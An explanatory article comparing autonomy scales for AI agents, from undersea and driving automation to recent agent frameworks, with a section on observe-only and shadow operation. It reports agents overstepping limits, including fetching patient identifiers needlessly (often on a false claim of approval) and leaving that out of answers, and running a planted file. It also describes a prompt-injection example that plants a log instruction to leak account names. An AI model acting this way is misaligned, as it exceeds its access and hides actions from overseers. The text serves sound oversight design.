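# Autonomy levels for AI agents: observe-only operation, human approval and graded schemes

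## What an autonomy level is and where the scales came from

An autonomy level is a step on a scale of how much an AI agent may do without a person. At the lowest level, the agent only reads and reports. At the levels in between, it acts once a person has approved the action, or acts by itself within set limits and reports what it did. At the highest level, it acts alone. Organisations that deploy agents use these scales to set who decides what. The central choice is whether an agent's actions should need a person's approval by default. The scales are much older than AI agents. Two researchers drew up the most widely cited one in 1978 for undersea vehicles, and the car industry followed with its own in 2014.

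### An agent that handles refunds

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps by using software tools. If a customer emails an online shop to ask for a refund, a chatbot could explain the refund policy, but an agent can settle the case. It reads the message, looks up the order, checks the delivery record, compares the dates with the policy, sends the money back and writes to the customer. Each request the agent makes to a piece of software, such as looking up the order or issuing the refund, is a tool call.

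Sean Falconer of the software company Confluent, surveying agent autonomy for VentureBeat, divides an agent into four parts: perception, a reasoning engine (usually a large language model), the tools through which it acts, and a goal. An ordinary chatbot lacks the goal and the tools. Other definitions are stricter. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) adopts a test from earlier work by Bommarito and colleagues, under which a system with only a goal, perception and action has "minimal agency". A fully agentic system also works in repeated cycles, adapts to feedback and has a defined stopping point. The refund agent would pass if it changed course when the delivery record contradicted the customer and stopped once it had issued the refund, refused it or handed the case over.

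The agent's tool calls differ in their effects. Reading an order doesn't change it, but a refund moves money and an email reaches a customer. Refunds and emails are therefore consequential actions, which change something outside the agent, for example by updating a record, making a payment or sending a message. Tool calls also differ in reversibility, meaning how fully and easily someone can undo them. The shop can try to recover a mistaken payment, but it can't undo an email that a customer has already read.

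### Capability, permission and autonomy

Capability is what an agent is technically able to do. A shop's refund agent, for example, can fill in a payment request correctly. Permission is what the shop allows the agent to do in this deployment, which in practice means its credentials for the payment system and any cap on them. The autonomy level determines whether the agent may use that permission by itself. The agent may be able to issue a refund and hold the credentials for it, but still need a person's consent each time.

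People who confuse these ideas can wrongly assume that a more capable model gives an agent more autonomy, or that requiring consent for every refund makes an agent harmless. The agent still has its credentials if the consent step fails. ARC scores an agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions, including autonomy, "action authority" (from read-only up to executing transactions), "system reach" and reversibility. An agent that needs a person for every action gets the lowest score for autonomy. If it can also execute transactions, it gets the highest score for action authority, and a single top score puts an agent in the high-risk tier. The refund agent is therefore high-risk even when a clerk approves every payment. Liu and colleagues chose this rule so that averaging would not hide one serious risk. The rule is blunt because it puts the closely supervised refund agent in the same tier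 as an unsupervised one, but the separate scores show an organisation where it is exposed.

Someone must also choose a default level for actions that haven't been assigned one. Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop* gives a simple example from a toolkit for building agents. It documents a component that pauses the agent before a tool call and checks whether the developer has put the tool on the allowed list, then whether the tool already counts as trusted. If either is true, the call goes ahead. Otherwise it waits for a person, and a refusal cancels it. Suppose the shop adds a tool for issuing vouchers and forgets to classify it. The first voucher waits for a clerk because human approval is the default. If unlisted tools were allowed to run by default, vouchers would go out without anyone seeing them. The component is optional, so its cautious default protects only shops whose developers have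 switched it on.

### Ten levels for undersea work

Most later scales derive from the ten-level scale in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people control undersea vehicles, and especially their mechanical arms and sensors, from a distance. Divers were then close to the limits of the depth at which they could work, and nobody knew how to build a robot that could do one-off jobs on the seabed by itself. The practical course was to keep a person in charge and hand parts of the work to a computer. For instance, an operator could record the movements for taking a nut off a bolt, have the computer repeat them, and take over with the control stick if something went wrong. The ten levels laid out the options for how much to hand over.

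Later writers mostly use the wording that *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) made popular. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) reprints it. The right-hand column applies this wording to the refund agent.

| Level | Wording of 2000 | The refund agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The computer offers no assistance; the human must take all decisions and actions | A clerk handles the case without it |
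| 2 | The computer offers a complete set of decision/action alternatives | It lists every remedy open under the policy |
| 3 | The computer narrows the selection down to a few | It shortlists a refund and a replacement |
| 4 | The computer suggests one alternative | It recommends a refund, which the clerk then makes |
| 5 | The computer executes that suggestion if the human approves | It pays once the clerk has agreed |
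| 6 | The computer allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution | It pays in ten minutes unless the clerk stops it |
| 7 | The computer executes automatically, then necessarily informs the human | It pays, then reports each refund to the clerk |
| 8 | The computer informs the human only if asked | It pays, and answers if the clerk enquires |
| 9 | The computer informs the human only if it, the computer, decides to | It pays, and reports the cases it picks out |
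| 10 | The computer decides everything and acts autonomously, ignoring the human | It pays, and no clerk has any part in it |

The lowest levels of the original 1978 scale were slightly different. At those levels, a human did all the work until the computer took over to carry out the decision, according to *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019).

The middle of the table matters most for AI agents. Level 5 requires human approval, so if the clerk is at lunch, the refund waits. At level 6 the clerk may see the same screen and the same proposed refund, but the payment goes through unless the clerk stops it. A busy or inattentive reviewer therefore delays valid refunds at level 5 and lets bad ones through at level 6. At level 7 the clerk can no longer prevent an action and can only correct it afterward, which helps to the extent that the action can be reversed. From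 level 7 to level 10 the agent's freedom to act stays the same, but the clerk learns less about what it did.

When a system gives the user limited time to respond to a proposal, its level depends on what happens when the time runs out. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) applied the ten levels to software in which a person and a computer explore data together through charts, and found only five of them in use. The most automated systems in the review acted first and then informed the user. Another system proposes to merge or split items and gives the user some time to accept or decline. It is at level 5 with a deadline if the proposal lapses when the time runs out, and at level 6 if the proposal goes ahead.

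Sheridan was surprised at how seriously people took the list, as Shneiderman reports, and the paper of 2000 did more than tidy its wording.

### Four stages of a task

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens wanted a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They split a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, so a system has a level of automation for each stage instead of a single overall level.

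Two shops can both use an agent to pay refunds but automate different parts of the work. In the first, the agent collects the records, works out whether the customer qualifies and picks the remedy, then sends the money once a clerk approves the payment. In the second, a clerk reads the file and decides, and the agent then pays at once. Both shops satisfy a rule that "a human is involved in every refund", so the rule doesn't distinguish a shop that has automated almost everything before the payment from one that leaves the judgement to its staff.

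The stages also give a more exact meaning to the lower autonomy levels now used for agents. An observe-only agent may read and report but take no consequential action, so it can be heavily automated in gathering and analysis and have no part in execution. With human approval, a person must approve the agent's choice before execution. By the time a refund request reaches the clerk, the agent has already collected the facts, interpreted them and settled on an answer. If it misread the delivery date, the clerk will see the wrong date too, unless he or she opens the original record. Parasuraman and colleagues began from the observation that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. The clerk, who used to decide cases, now checks the agent's decisions, which calls for a different kind of attention.

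### The driving levels and the operational design domain

The other source of today's agent scales is J3016, which the engineering standards body SAE International first issued in January 2014. The current edition is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration still relied on that edition in *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026), a rule it proposed in March. J3016 began as a shared vocabulary for engineers and, according to *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), expanded over time to recognise the human roles in driving automation. Liu and colleagues trace the scales for AI agents back through J3016 to Sheridan and Verplank, and cite it as proof that both regulation and industry practice can be based on levels.

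Its six levels run from 0, where a person does all the driving, to 5, where the car can do all of it. The levels differ in who watches the road and who must take over when something goes wrong. Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* describes these roles. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both, but the driver supervises throughout and steps in as necessary. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide, gives the rule of thumb that a person who is expected to pay attention is still driving. At Level 3 the system does all the driving while it is engaged. The person may stop watching, but must take over promptly when the system signals. At Level 4 nobody has to take over, because the system can bring the car to a safe condition itself, for example by pulling over. Level 5 removes the limits on where and when the system can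 drive.

No level of J3016 has a person approve each manoeuvre, because traffic moves too fast. The scale goes directly from a driver who supervises continuously to one who takes over when asked. Software agents can usually wait for approval, but an organisation that adopts the driving levels unchanged will have no level that represents it.

Two of SAE's rules carry over better to AI agents. First, a level describes the role the design gives each party, not how well they perform it. A driver who neglects the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. Likewise, an agent remains at the human-approval level even if its reviewer approves everything unread, so the label is no evidence that the review works. Second, SAE assigns the level to the feature in use, not to the vehicle, because one car may offer several features at different levels. A refund agent might similarly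 send delivery updates by itself, ask before it issues a payment, and only report on suspected fraud.

Agent designers most often borrow the idea of an operational design domain, the conditions under which a system is meant to work, such as road type, weather, place and time of day. NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025), a proposal for a voluntary oversight scheme, cites California's permit for Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system. Drive Pilot may operate only on highways, in daylight, at up to 40 miles per hour, and not in construction zones, heavy rain or heavy fog. A Level 3 system must also detect when it is about to leave its domain and alert the driver in time to take over.

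Sheridan and Verplank's levels include no such domain. Level 7 lets the computer act and then report, but doesn't specify which actions it may take or how large they can be. Adding a domain to level 7 gives bounded autonomy, in which an agent acts without approval inside set limits and reports what it did. The shop might let its agent refund up to €50 on domestic orders less than 30 days old and send every other case to a clerk.

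It is less clear how widely the idea applies. Writing in VentureBeat, Falconer counts defining a digital agent's safe operating boundary among the biggest unsolved problems in the field, because the internet changes without notice. Sites alter their layout overnight, and interfaces the agent depends on disappear. He advises restricting agents to a limited set of tools, data sources and actions. The refund agent is an easy case by that standard, since the shop owns the order system and can write the limits as a few checks on amount, country and date. Even there, the checks catch only what the shop can measure, so a €40 claim from a customer who is lying about a parcel would pass all of them.

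## Autonomy scales for AI agents side by side

Since 2025, researchers, companies and industry bodies have published autonomy scales specifically for AI agents. Most run from an agent that only reads, through one that needs a person's approval, to one that acts largely alone, but they divide and number these steps differently. On some scales a level 2 agent may issue a refund once a clerk approves it, while on another it may only give advice. An organisation that writes "level 2" into a policy therefore needs to name the scale and state what the agent may do.

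### Scales ordered by what must happen before an action

The easiest scales to apply are ordered by what must happen before an agent takes a consequential action. One example is *The Agentic Trust Framework*, published in February 2026 by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, which uses job titles for its four levels. An Intern (level 1) may read data from authorised sources, analyse it, write reports and flag items for people, but may not change records, send messages or start workflows. A Junior agent (level 2) may also recommend specific actions and prepare transactions, but needs explicit human approval to carry them out. A Senior agent (level 3) carries out approved types of action by itself within set limits, and tells people what it did and why. A Principal (level 4) runs an approved domain by itself and escalates only unusual cases. Agents must meet set criteria to move up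 a level.

Agents begin making recommendations at level 2. The Alliance reports that a healthcare IT team using the framework kept its agent at level 1 for two weeks, during which it summarised data and flagged possible problems but proposed no remedies.

*AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026), a method for working out what an organisation needs before it deploys an agent, uses five finer steps called Risk-Aligned Independence Levels. At level 0 (Assist), the agent retrieves, summarises or presents information but has no mandate to recommend anything. At level 1 (Recommend), it analyses and recommends, and a person decides and acts. At level 2 (Act with Approval), it needs explicit human approval for each consequential external action, but not for each search or draft. At level 3 (Bounded Autonomous), it carries out a defined class of consequential actions without individual approval and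 escalates at set boundaries. At level 4 (High-Authority Autonomous), it coordinates broader tasks under supervision.

The distinction between levels 0 and 1 matters even though neither agent can change anything. Cuneo and colleagues point out that a recommendation can have consequences even if the agent never executes it. For example, a clerk who reads "refund recommended" before opening the file has a different task from one who reads only the delivery date.

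The worked example is a fictional bank whose assistant explains bills and prepares payments. The client must approve each payment, so the assistant is at level 2. A separate authorisation to invest within limits could later put its investing work at level 3. The level is only a summary. A longer document, the Agent Operating Envelope, sets the accounts, tools, payees and limits, and it takes precedence over the level. The method has not been tested in a real organisation.

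A trading scale comes very close to these five steps. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, defines it as part of a set of rules called TGP v0.1, the Trading Governance Profile:

- **A0:** the agent only observes, without even analysing.
- **A1:** it may analyse, explain, recommend and draft proposals, but can't itself cause a consequential effect.
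- **A2:** it may take a consequential action only after human approval or an equivalent outside confirmation.
- **A3:** it acts by itself within a bounded set of powers.
- **A4:** it may also delegate bounded powers to other agents below it.

The top level, A4, differs from the one in AI-GRACE. A trading agent reaches it by gaining the right to delegate, and may be supervised just as closely as before. Shajari also makes approval a separate setting, with the values none, human and dual. In a sample configuration, the agent has a ceiling of A3 and may place orders of up to $30,000, but any order above $20,000 needs a person's approval. Whether the agent can trade alone therefore depends on the size of the order, even though its level stays the same. Shajari doesn't present these levels as universal.

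Cuneo and Shajari each have a separate level for agents that only recommend actions. The Agentic Trust Framework groups these agents at level 2 with agents that act after approval. An agent that only recommends refunds needs no payment credentials, but one that pays them after approval must hold credentials and could make unapproved payments if the approval step fails.

### Approving a step, a plan or a boundary

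The Alliance had published a different scale five days before the Agentic Trust Framework. In *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, the Alliance's chief executive, Jim Reavis (2026), proposes six levels modelled on the driving standard J3016. He offers the scale for discussion rather than as a finished proposal.

At Level 0 the AI system supplies information, analysis or recommendations and people perform every action. At Level 1 a person must approve each action before the agent takes it. At Level 2 a person approves a whole plan or batch, which the agent then carries out. At Level 3 the agent decides and acts within boundaries, such as approving expenses of up to $1,000, and asks a person about anything beyond them. At Level 4 it works across a broad scope while people watch for anomalies and step in if they see any. At Level 5 it can set its own goals and perhaps modify its own behaviour.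 Reavis considers Level 5 unfit for businesses today because the controls it would need don't exist.

Level 2 of Reavis's scale covers batch approval, a common arrangement that the other scales mostly leave out. Suppose the refund agent draws up sixty refunds overnight and the clerk approves the list with one click. The clerk has approved every payment but may not have looked at any of them individually. The agent would fail the AI-GRACE test for level 2, which requires approval of each consequential action. Because Reavis gives batch approval its own level, an organisation can see that it has moved a step away from case-by-case review.

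*The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, sorts agents into four "scopes" and illustrates each with a calendar agent. In Scope 1 (No Agency) the agent looks for times when two colleagues are both free, and the user books the meeting. In Scope 2 (Prescribed Agency) it proposes a time and sends the invitation once the user approves. In Scope 3 (Supervised Agency) the user asks for a meeting and the agent books the best slot without seeking approval. In Scope 4 (Full Agency) the agent acts without being asked. It reads a summary of an earlier meeting, notices that six people agreed to meet on Friday, and books the session.

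In a post for public-sector customers, AWS says that in Scope 2 a person approves each proposed action before it runs, while in Scope 3 the agent acts within defined boundaries without that approval. AWS says this distinction is where many organisations need the most clarity.

Scope 4 depends on who starts the work, which is hard to decide for the refund agent. It starts when a customer's email arrives, not when a staff member asks it to, which suggests Scope 4. But AWS also allows a Scope 3 task to come from a workflow that people manage, and the shop could reasonably describe its inbox that way. The agent might have the same €50 limit under either reading. Who starts the work matters more for a calendar agent, because an unrequested action can surprise the person it acts for.

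### A level that accepts reversibility instead of approval

Most of these scales treat human approval as a condition of its own. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, treat it as one of several ways to limit harm. They work at the oil company ExxonMobil and wrote their scale for its internal reviews of AI projects. It has five Allowed Autonomy Levels, each with a nickname for the person's role:

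- **A1, "hands on":** the agent performs a single bounded task when a person calls it.
- **A2, "instructions on":** it gives recommendations and analyses, and people carry out everything.
- **A3, "eyes on":** it carries out tasks of several steps under supervision. Its actions must have human approval, be reversible to a previous step, or come with some means of limiting the damage.
- **A4, "mind on":** people set the goals, success criteria and limits in advance, and don't approve individual actions, some of which may be irreversible.
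- **A5, "mind off":** people set policies, and the agent makes and executes decisions within them without step-by-step supervision.

Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3.

A3 is deliberately broad because supervised actions and easily reversed actions both do limited harm. The scheme's example of a reversible action is an agent committing a change to a code repository, where the earlier version is still available. Commands to an industrial chemical process don't qualify. But the label "A3" doesn't show whether a person saw the action before it happened. A refund agent that waits for a clerk's approval is at A3, and so is one that pays immediately if the shop can get the money back. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the two would be two levels apart.

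*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) separates an action's reversibility from its need for approval. Reversibility depends on what the tool does and what it takes to undo it, whereas the need for approval depends on how the designers divided control between the person and the agent. Keeping the two separate is more useful to an organization writing rules, because it can record that a bank transfer is hard to reverse and then decide who must approve one.

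### Levels named after the user's role

The scale that later writers most often adopt comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. The user is whoever made the request, which may be another AI agent. The five levels are named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

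The comparison varies only the level of autonomy. At each level, the same agent, with the same model and tools, receives the same request: to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

At L1, the user is an **operator** who plans and does the research while the agent helps on demand, for example by suggesting search terms or summarising a report. If the agent proposes an action unprompted, it waits for approval. At L2, the user is a **collaborator** who shares the planning and the work with the agent. The user might give the agent the reading and keep the data analysis, and can take over the agent's part at any time. At L3, the user is a **consultant** and the agent leads. The agent asks which literature to explore further and accepts comments, but the user may have no way to take control directly.

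With the user as **approver** (L4), the agent contacts the user only about obstacles it can't resolve alone, such as failures, missing passwords and consequential actions that need a signature. Before the work begins, the user can specify which actions need approval. The agent displays its plan but doesn't ask for comments on it. Feng and colleagues illustrate the difference from L3 with the format of a final report. The agent might ask a consultant (L3) what the report should achieve, but it asks an approver to confirm a format it has already picked.

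When the user is an **observer** (L5), the agent makes every decision. The user can read its activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, but can't otherwise influence the work. Feng and colleagues think the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They think such agents might be justified in a closed environment, or where the material is so complex that a user's interventions would introduce errors.

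### The refund agent on seven scales

The table places five versions of the refund agent on each scale. The first only reports the facts of a case. The second also recommends a remedy, and the clerk makes any payment. The third pays after the clerk approves. The fourth is the bounded agent, which refunds up to €50 and reports what it did. The fifth settles complaints of every kind while staff watch. The Cloud Security Alliance itself lists refunds within limits as a use for its level 3. The other placements come from applying each scale's published definitions to the shop.

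| Scale | Reports the facts | Recommends; clerk pays | Pays after clerk approves | Pays up to €50, then reports | Settles all complaints; staff watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Trust Framework (Cloud Security Alliance) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| AI-GRACE (Cuneo and colleagues) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| TGP v0.1 (Shajari) | A0 | A1 | A2 | A3 | A3, or A4 if it delegates |
| Six-level proposal (Reavis) | 0 | 0 | 1, or 2 for a batch | 3 | 4 |
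| Scoping matrix (AWS) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3, or 4 if self-starting | 3, or 4 if self-starting |
| Allowed Autonomy Levels (Zheng and colleagues) | A1 or A2 | A2 | A3 | A3 or A4 | A4 or A5 |
| User roles (Feng and colleagues) | L1 on request, L5 unattended | L1 or L2 | L4, or L1 if the clerk directs the work | L4 | L5 |

Four of the seven scales put case-by-case human approval at level 2. Reavis puts it at level 1, Zheng and colleagues at A3, and Feng and colleagues usually at L4, one step from the top. These differences are only partly due to some scales starting at 0 and others at 1. AI-GRACE starts at 0 and the Agentic Trust Framework at 1, and both put approval at level 2 only because the Agentic Trust Framework merges two steps that AI-GRACE keeps separate.

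Scales that label their levels with the letter A are especially easy to confuse. An "A2" agent at ExxonMobil gives advice and can't act, while an "A2" trading agent under TGP v0.1 can place an order as soon as a person agrees. If a company used one scale for its risk review and the other for its software, the reviewers could authorise an agent that only advises and the engineers could build one that holds trading credentials.

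Some disagreements are about how to classify recommendations. Reavis groups recommending with providing information, because in both cases people take all the actions that follow. AWS has moved toward the same grouping in its shorter guide, also called the *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, where Scope 1 agents provide "information and recommendations". The Agentic Trust Framework groups recommending with acting after approval. Yet the Alliance presents its levels 1 to 4 as aligned with AWS's Scopes 1 to 4. The alignment fails for an agent that can recommend refunds but not pay them, which is in Scope 1 but at level 2. The top levels also match only loosely, since a Principal agent is defined by how freely it acts in its domain and a Scope 4 agent by its ability to start its own work.

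The name "approver" is the easiest to misread, because the approver at L4 sees only the actions that someone has marked for approval and the obstacles the agent can't get past. If a shop marks all payments, the clerk sees every refund. If it marks only payments above €50, the agent makes the smaller ones alone. Both agents are at L4, so the level alone doesn't show whether refunds need human approval. An agent at L1 also waits for approval, but there the user directs the whole task.

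*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, classifies each agent from L1 to L5. It separately records which actions need explicit approval, whether one approval covers all later actions, and whether the user can revoke it. A buyer who wants to know if an agent asks before it pays needs the approval record.

For the same reason, a default of "all agents start at level 2" would be unsafe across departments that use different scales. The rule "No payment without a clerk's agreement" means the same thing on all seven scales. If the rule also required the clerk to agree to each payment, a single click approving a batch would not count.

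### Who the observer is

In the Agentic Trust Framework, "observe only" describes the most restricted agent, which may only look and report. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the observer is the user, who can do little except watch the agent run itself. Liu and colleagues adopt this second meaning in their risk classification, where the observer level means full autonomy for the agent. An instruction to run an agent "at observer level" could therefore result in either the most restricted deployment or a fully autonomous one.

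The two scales can place the same agent at opposite ends. Suppose the shop has an unsupervised agent with read-only credentials review orders overnight and write a report on possible fraud. In the Agentic Trust Framework it is an Intern, because it can't change a record or send a message. By Feng and colleagues' definition it can be at L5, because it needs no user involvement. Both classifications are correct, because the Alliance's lowest level limits what the agent may affect, while Feng and colleagues' highest level describes how little a person takes part. A policy that required extra safeguards for every L5 agent would add them needlessly to this harmless one, while a policy that approved every unsupervised agent with a modest job might let through some whose credentials allow more than the job requires.

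*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) places observe-only operation below its level zero, at "Pre-L0", and an agent needs a person's authorisation to leave it. The levels apply to each skill separately, so one agent can be at several levels at once. Scales also use the same role names differently. A scale by Morris and colleagues, which Lassiter and Bent reproduce in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), also has a consultant and a collaborator, but these are roles of the AI system, and they come in the opposite order.

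Some scales use a different basis. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) defines five tiers partly by who or what takes over when the agent can't continue, much as the driving levels do. It also gives the status U, which is not a level of autonomy, to agents about which no reliability claim is available. The firm must then fix the gap, suspend the agent or formally accept a high risk. The seven scales in the table have no such status, so a shop can assign its refund agent a level without ever having tested it.

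### Autonomy as a design decision

Feng and colleagues' main argument is that developers choose an agent's autonomy, and that it doesn't simply rise with capability. Their research example describes five agents that have the same model, tools, environment and request but involve the user to different degrees. Since capability is the same in all five, the difference must come from design. A highly capable agent can be built to consult its user before every action, and a weak one can safely run alone if the task is simple and well defined.

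They also separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Agency depends heavily on tools. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, yet it may process thousands of sums in the background without supervision. An agent with many tools has more agency, but it has less autonomy if it stops regularly for feedback.

If an agent's level of autonomy is a choice, someone is responsible for making it, and a new model is not by itself a reason to remove human approval. Developers can still require approval for even the strongest model, but the argument doesn't show which level they should choose. A developer could accept all of it and still decide that approval is too burdensome.

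Zheng and colleagues, writing about company governance, similarly separate autonomy from capability. Their capability scale runs from C1, a system that returns a result when called, to C5, one that could run a whole operation independently. Two deployed systems show how the two scales work together. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is rated C4 because it can plan and carry out the whole repair, but ExxonMobil runs it at A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data downstream. The second helps engineers who must review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is rated C3, but the company allows it only A2 because a mistake in sizing equipment can't be undone once the equipment is down a well. At that level, the system advises and engineers decide.

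The ExxonMobil scheme is stricter than Feng and colleagues' in that each capability level caps a system's permission, so a C3 system can have at most A3. Feng and colleagues would let a limited agent run entirely alone on a simple enough task. The cap suits a company whose mistakes can injure people, but it would be harder to defend for an agent that only sorts incoming mail, since a modest model may be enough for that job.

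AWS also distinguishes what an agent may do from how independently it does it, and gives the example of an agent with many powers that needs approval for each action. Its matrix has no good place for that agent, because both qualities rise together from Scope 1 to Scope 4, going from none to limited to high to full. The agent would have to go in Scope 2, whose label describes its powers as limited. The refund agent is this kind of system if it can issue payments, change orders and write to customers, with a clerk approving each step.

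Feng and colleagues' proposal for measuring autonomy partly undermines their distinction. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as L5. If it fails, the evaluator adds approvals, then consultation, and so on until it succeeds, and the help it needed determines its level. An agent built to wait for approval would fail the first round, as it should, because nobody is there to reply. An agent built to run alone would also fail if it kept misreading delivery dates. The test would then give it a lower level because of its errors, although its designers gave the user no part in its work.

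Capability also still matters after the designers have chosen a low level. Feng and colleagues compare an L5 agent that can earn money on its own with an L4 agent that needs one simple approval to do the same. Some company safety frameworks would rate the L4 agent as safer because it didn't complete the task alone. Feng and colleagues argue that the two carry similar risks if a user can be expected to click "approve". Their list of open problems for L4 includes users who approve without paying attention, and agents that exploit this to gain more freedom.

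## Observe-only agents

An observe-only agent only reads and reports, so it has no actions to approve, and an inattentive approver can't let a bad one through. This makes observe-only operation an obvious place to start a new agent. Its safety depends on whether the agent is truly unable to act and on what people do with its reports.

### What the agent receives and produces

The Cloud Security Alliance lists security monitoring among the typical jobs for an agent at this level. A company's monitoring software raises an alert when it detects something odd, such as an employee logging in from two countries within an hour. An observe-only agent receives a copy of each alert and can query the login records, the list of company laptops and the notes on past incidents. It writes a short report on who logged in, from where, and whether that person had a trip booked. An analyst reads the report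 and handles the case.

The agent may not change records, send messages or start workflows, so it can't close the alert, disable the account or email the employee. It must also hold no credentials that would let it do any of these things.

An observe-only agent can still make changes if its reports trigger automated workflows. This is easy to overlook because the reports have to be stored somewhere. For example, if a ticketing system locks an account whenever a ticket is tagged "critical", an agent that files its reports as tickets can lock accounts. It is safer for the software around the agent to collect its text and put it on a page that only people read.

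### Why instructions are not enough

An agent told not to change anything can still break that rule unintentionally. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested agents in folders containing a planted file that programs could load in place of a genuine software library. In one trial, an agent built on Qwen3.8-max wrote that it should not run the file, but then ran a program that imported a library, and the library loaded the file. In another trial, an agent using the same model recognised the danger, isolated every later run and avoided the file.

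The restriction therefore has to be enforced where the agent's reasoning can't affect it. The company gives the agent its own account instead of an analyst's login, and each system gives that account read-only access. If the agent tries to disable an employee's account, the login system blocks it, whatever led to the attempt. The developer also removes every tool that can write data, and runs the agent on an isolated machine that can reach only named systems. Shajari similarly argues that the check that matters is the one protecting the system the action would affect.

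Read-only access still needs checking system by system. Some web links, such as "confirm" links in emails, perform an action as soon as a program opens them. An agent that reads configuration files may find an administrator's password and could use it to make changes. The healthcare IT team in the Cloud Security Alliance's example chose to start with read-only access after a near miss with an automated workflow that had too many privileges.

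### The risks of reading

Even with writing fully blocked, the Alliance lists three remaining kinds of damage: disclosure of information, incorrect analysis and consumption of resources.

Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026), in *Accessed, never disclosed*, tested whether medical agents look up patients' identities when they don't need to. They made 100 synthetic patient records and planted a distinctive marker among the identifiers in each, so they could search for it in the agent's answer. They then asked agents built on five models clinical questions that could be answered without knowing who the patient was. The researchers varied how strictly the instructions limited access to identifiers and how the user phrased the request.

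Three of the models often fetched identifiers anyway. Stricter instructions reduced this from 14–97% of trials under the weakest policy to 1–7% under the strictest. The models broke the rules most often when the user falsely claimed that someone had already approved the access. Across the three stricter policies, these models fetched identifiers in 43% to 76% of trials when the user made that claim, and in about 1% or fewer when the user only asked the question. An agent should therefore not rely on a user's claim that access was approved, and the system that controls access needs its own record of approvals.

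The answers often gave no sign of the lookup. Under the strictest policy, the marker was missing from 48% to 93% of the final answers for which an agent had fetched identifiers. A reviewer who checks only the agent's reports would miss these lookups, so someone also has to check the access log. The extra data did not clearly improve the answers.

Claude Opus 4.8 never fetched identifiers needlessly, but under one policy it skipped 15% of the lookups that tasks required. Lee and colleagues recommend giving an agent the identifier tool only for the types of task that need it, if the organisation can sort tasks that way.

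A query can also carry data out of the company. Suppose the security agent finds a strange web address in an alert and looks it up with an outside service. If the address contains an employee's name or a password-reset code, the service receives that too. An attacker could exploit this by planting an instruction in a log entry for the agent to open a certain web page and add recent account names to its address. No company record would change, but the names would reach the attacker's server. Read-only credentials don't prevent this, so the isolated machine also needs a short list of permitted destinations.

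Queries also use resources. An agent stuck in a loop could keep repeating a paid lookup or slow down a database that other people need, unless someone caps its queries. Shajari therefore makes the controls on informational actions depend on whether they disclose data or consume resources, instead of treating these actions as automatically authorised.

An agent that can only observe and report can still be dangerous, because people may act on its mistakes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, studied an early version of AI Consult, a tool that advises clinicians at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya. The tool could not change anything itself. Physicians reviewed 1,469 of its responses and found potentially harmful recommendations in 115. Clinicians had fully or partly adopted this advice in 67 of those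 cases, although follow-up found no patient who came to harm. The tool also helped remove or reduce a risk in the clinician's own notes in 118 cases.

### Shadow operation

An agent reviewing the odd login could report only that the account was used in Lisbon and Singapore 40 minutes apart, or it could also recommend disabling the account. In shadow operation, the agent decides to disable the account, and software logs that decision without carrying it out or showing it to anyone. The analyst handles the case as usual, and the company later compares the analyst's decision with the agent's.

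Medical researchers call this a silent trial or silent deployment. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) defines it as running a tool on live cases while hiding its output from the people making decisions. Unlike a recommendation, a hidden decision can't mislead the analyst. Hiding the agent's decisions also keeps the comparison fair, because analysts who saw them might copy them.

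To make an agent observe-only, a developer replaces each tool that would change something with a stand-in that only logs the request. The stand-in has to send the agent some reply. If it reports that an account has been disabled, the agent continues with a false belief. If it reports that nothing happened, the agent may try something else it wouldn't have tried in real use. Either way, the log is most reliable up to the first action in each case.

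The term "shadow mode" is also used loosely. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* applies it to a comparison based on 493 past hospital admissions, which can't show how a system performs on live data. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals deploy AI, found that methods for silent trials vary and no standard exists. A buyer who hears that an agent "passed shadow mode" should ask whether it ran on live cases and whether staff could see its output.

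### Evidence from silent trials

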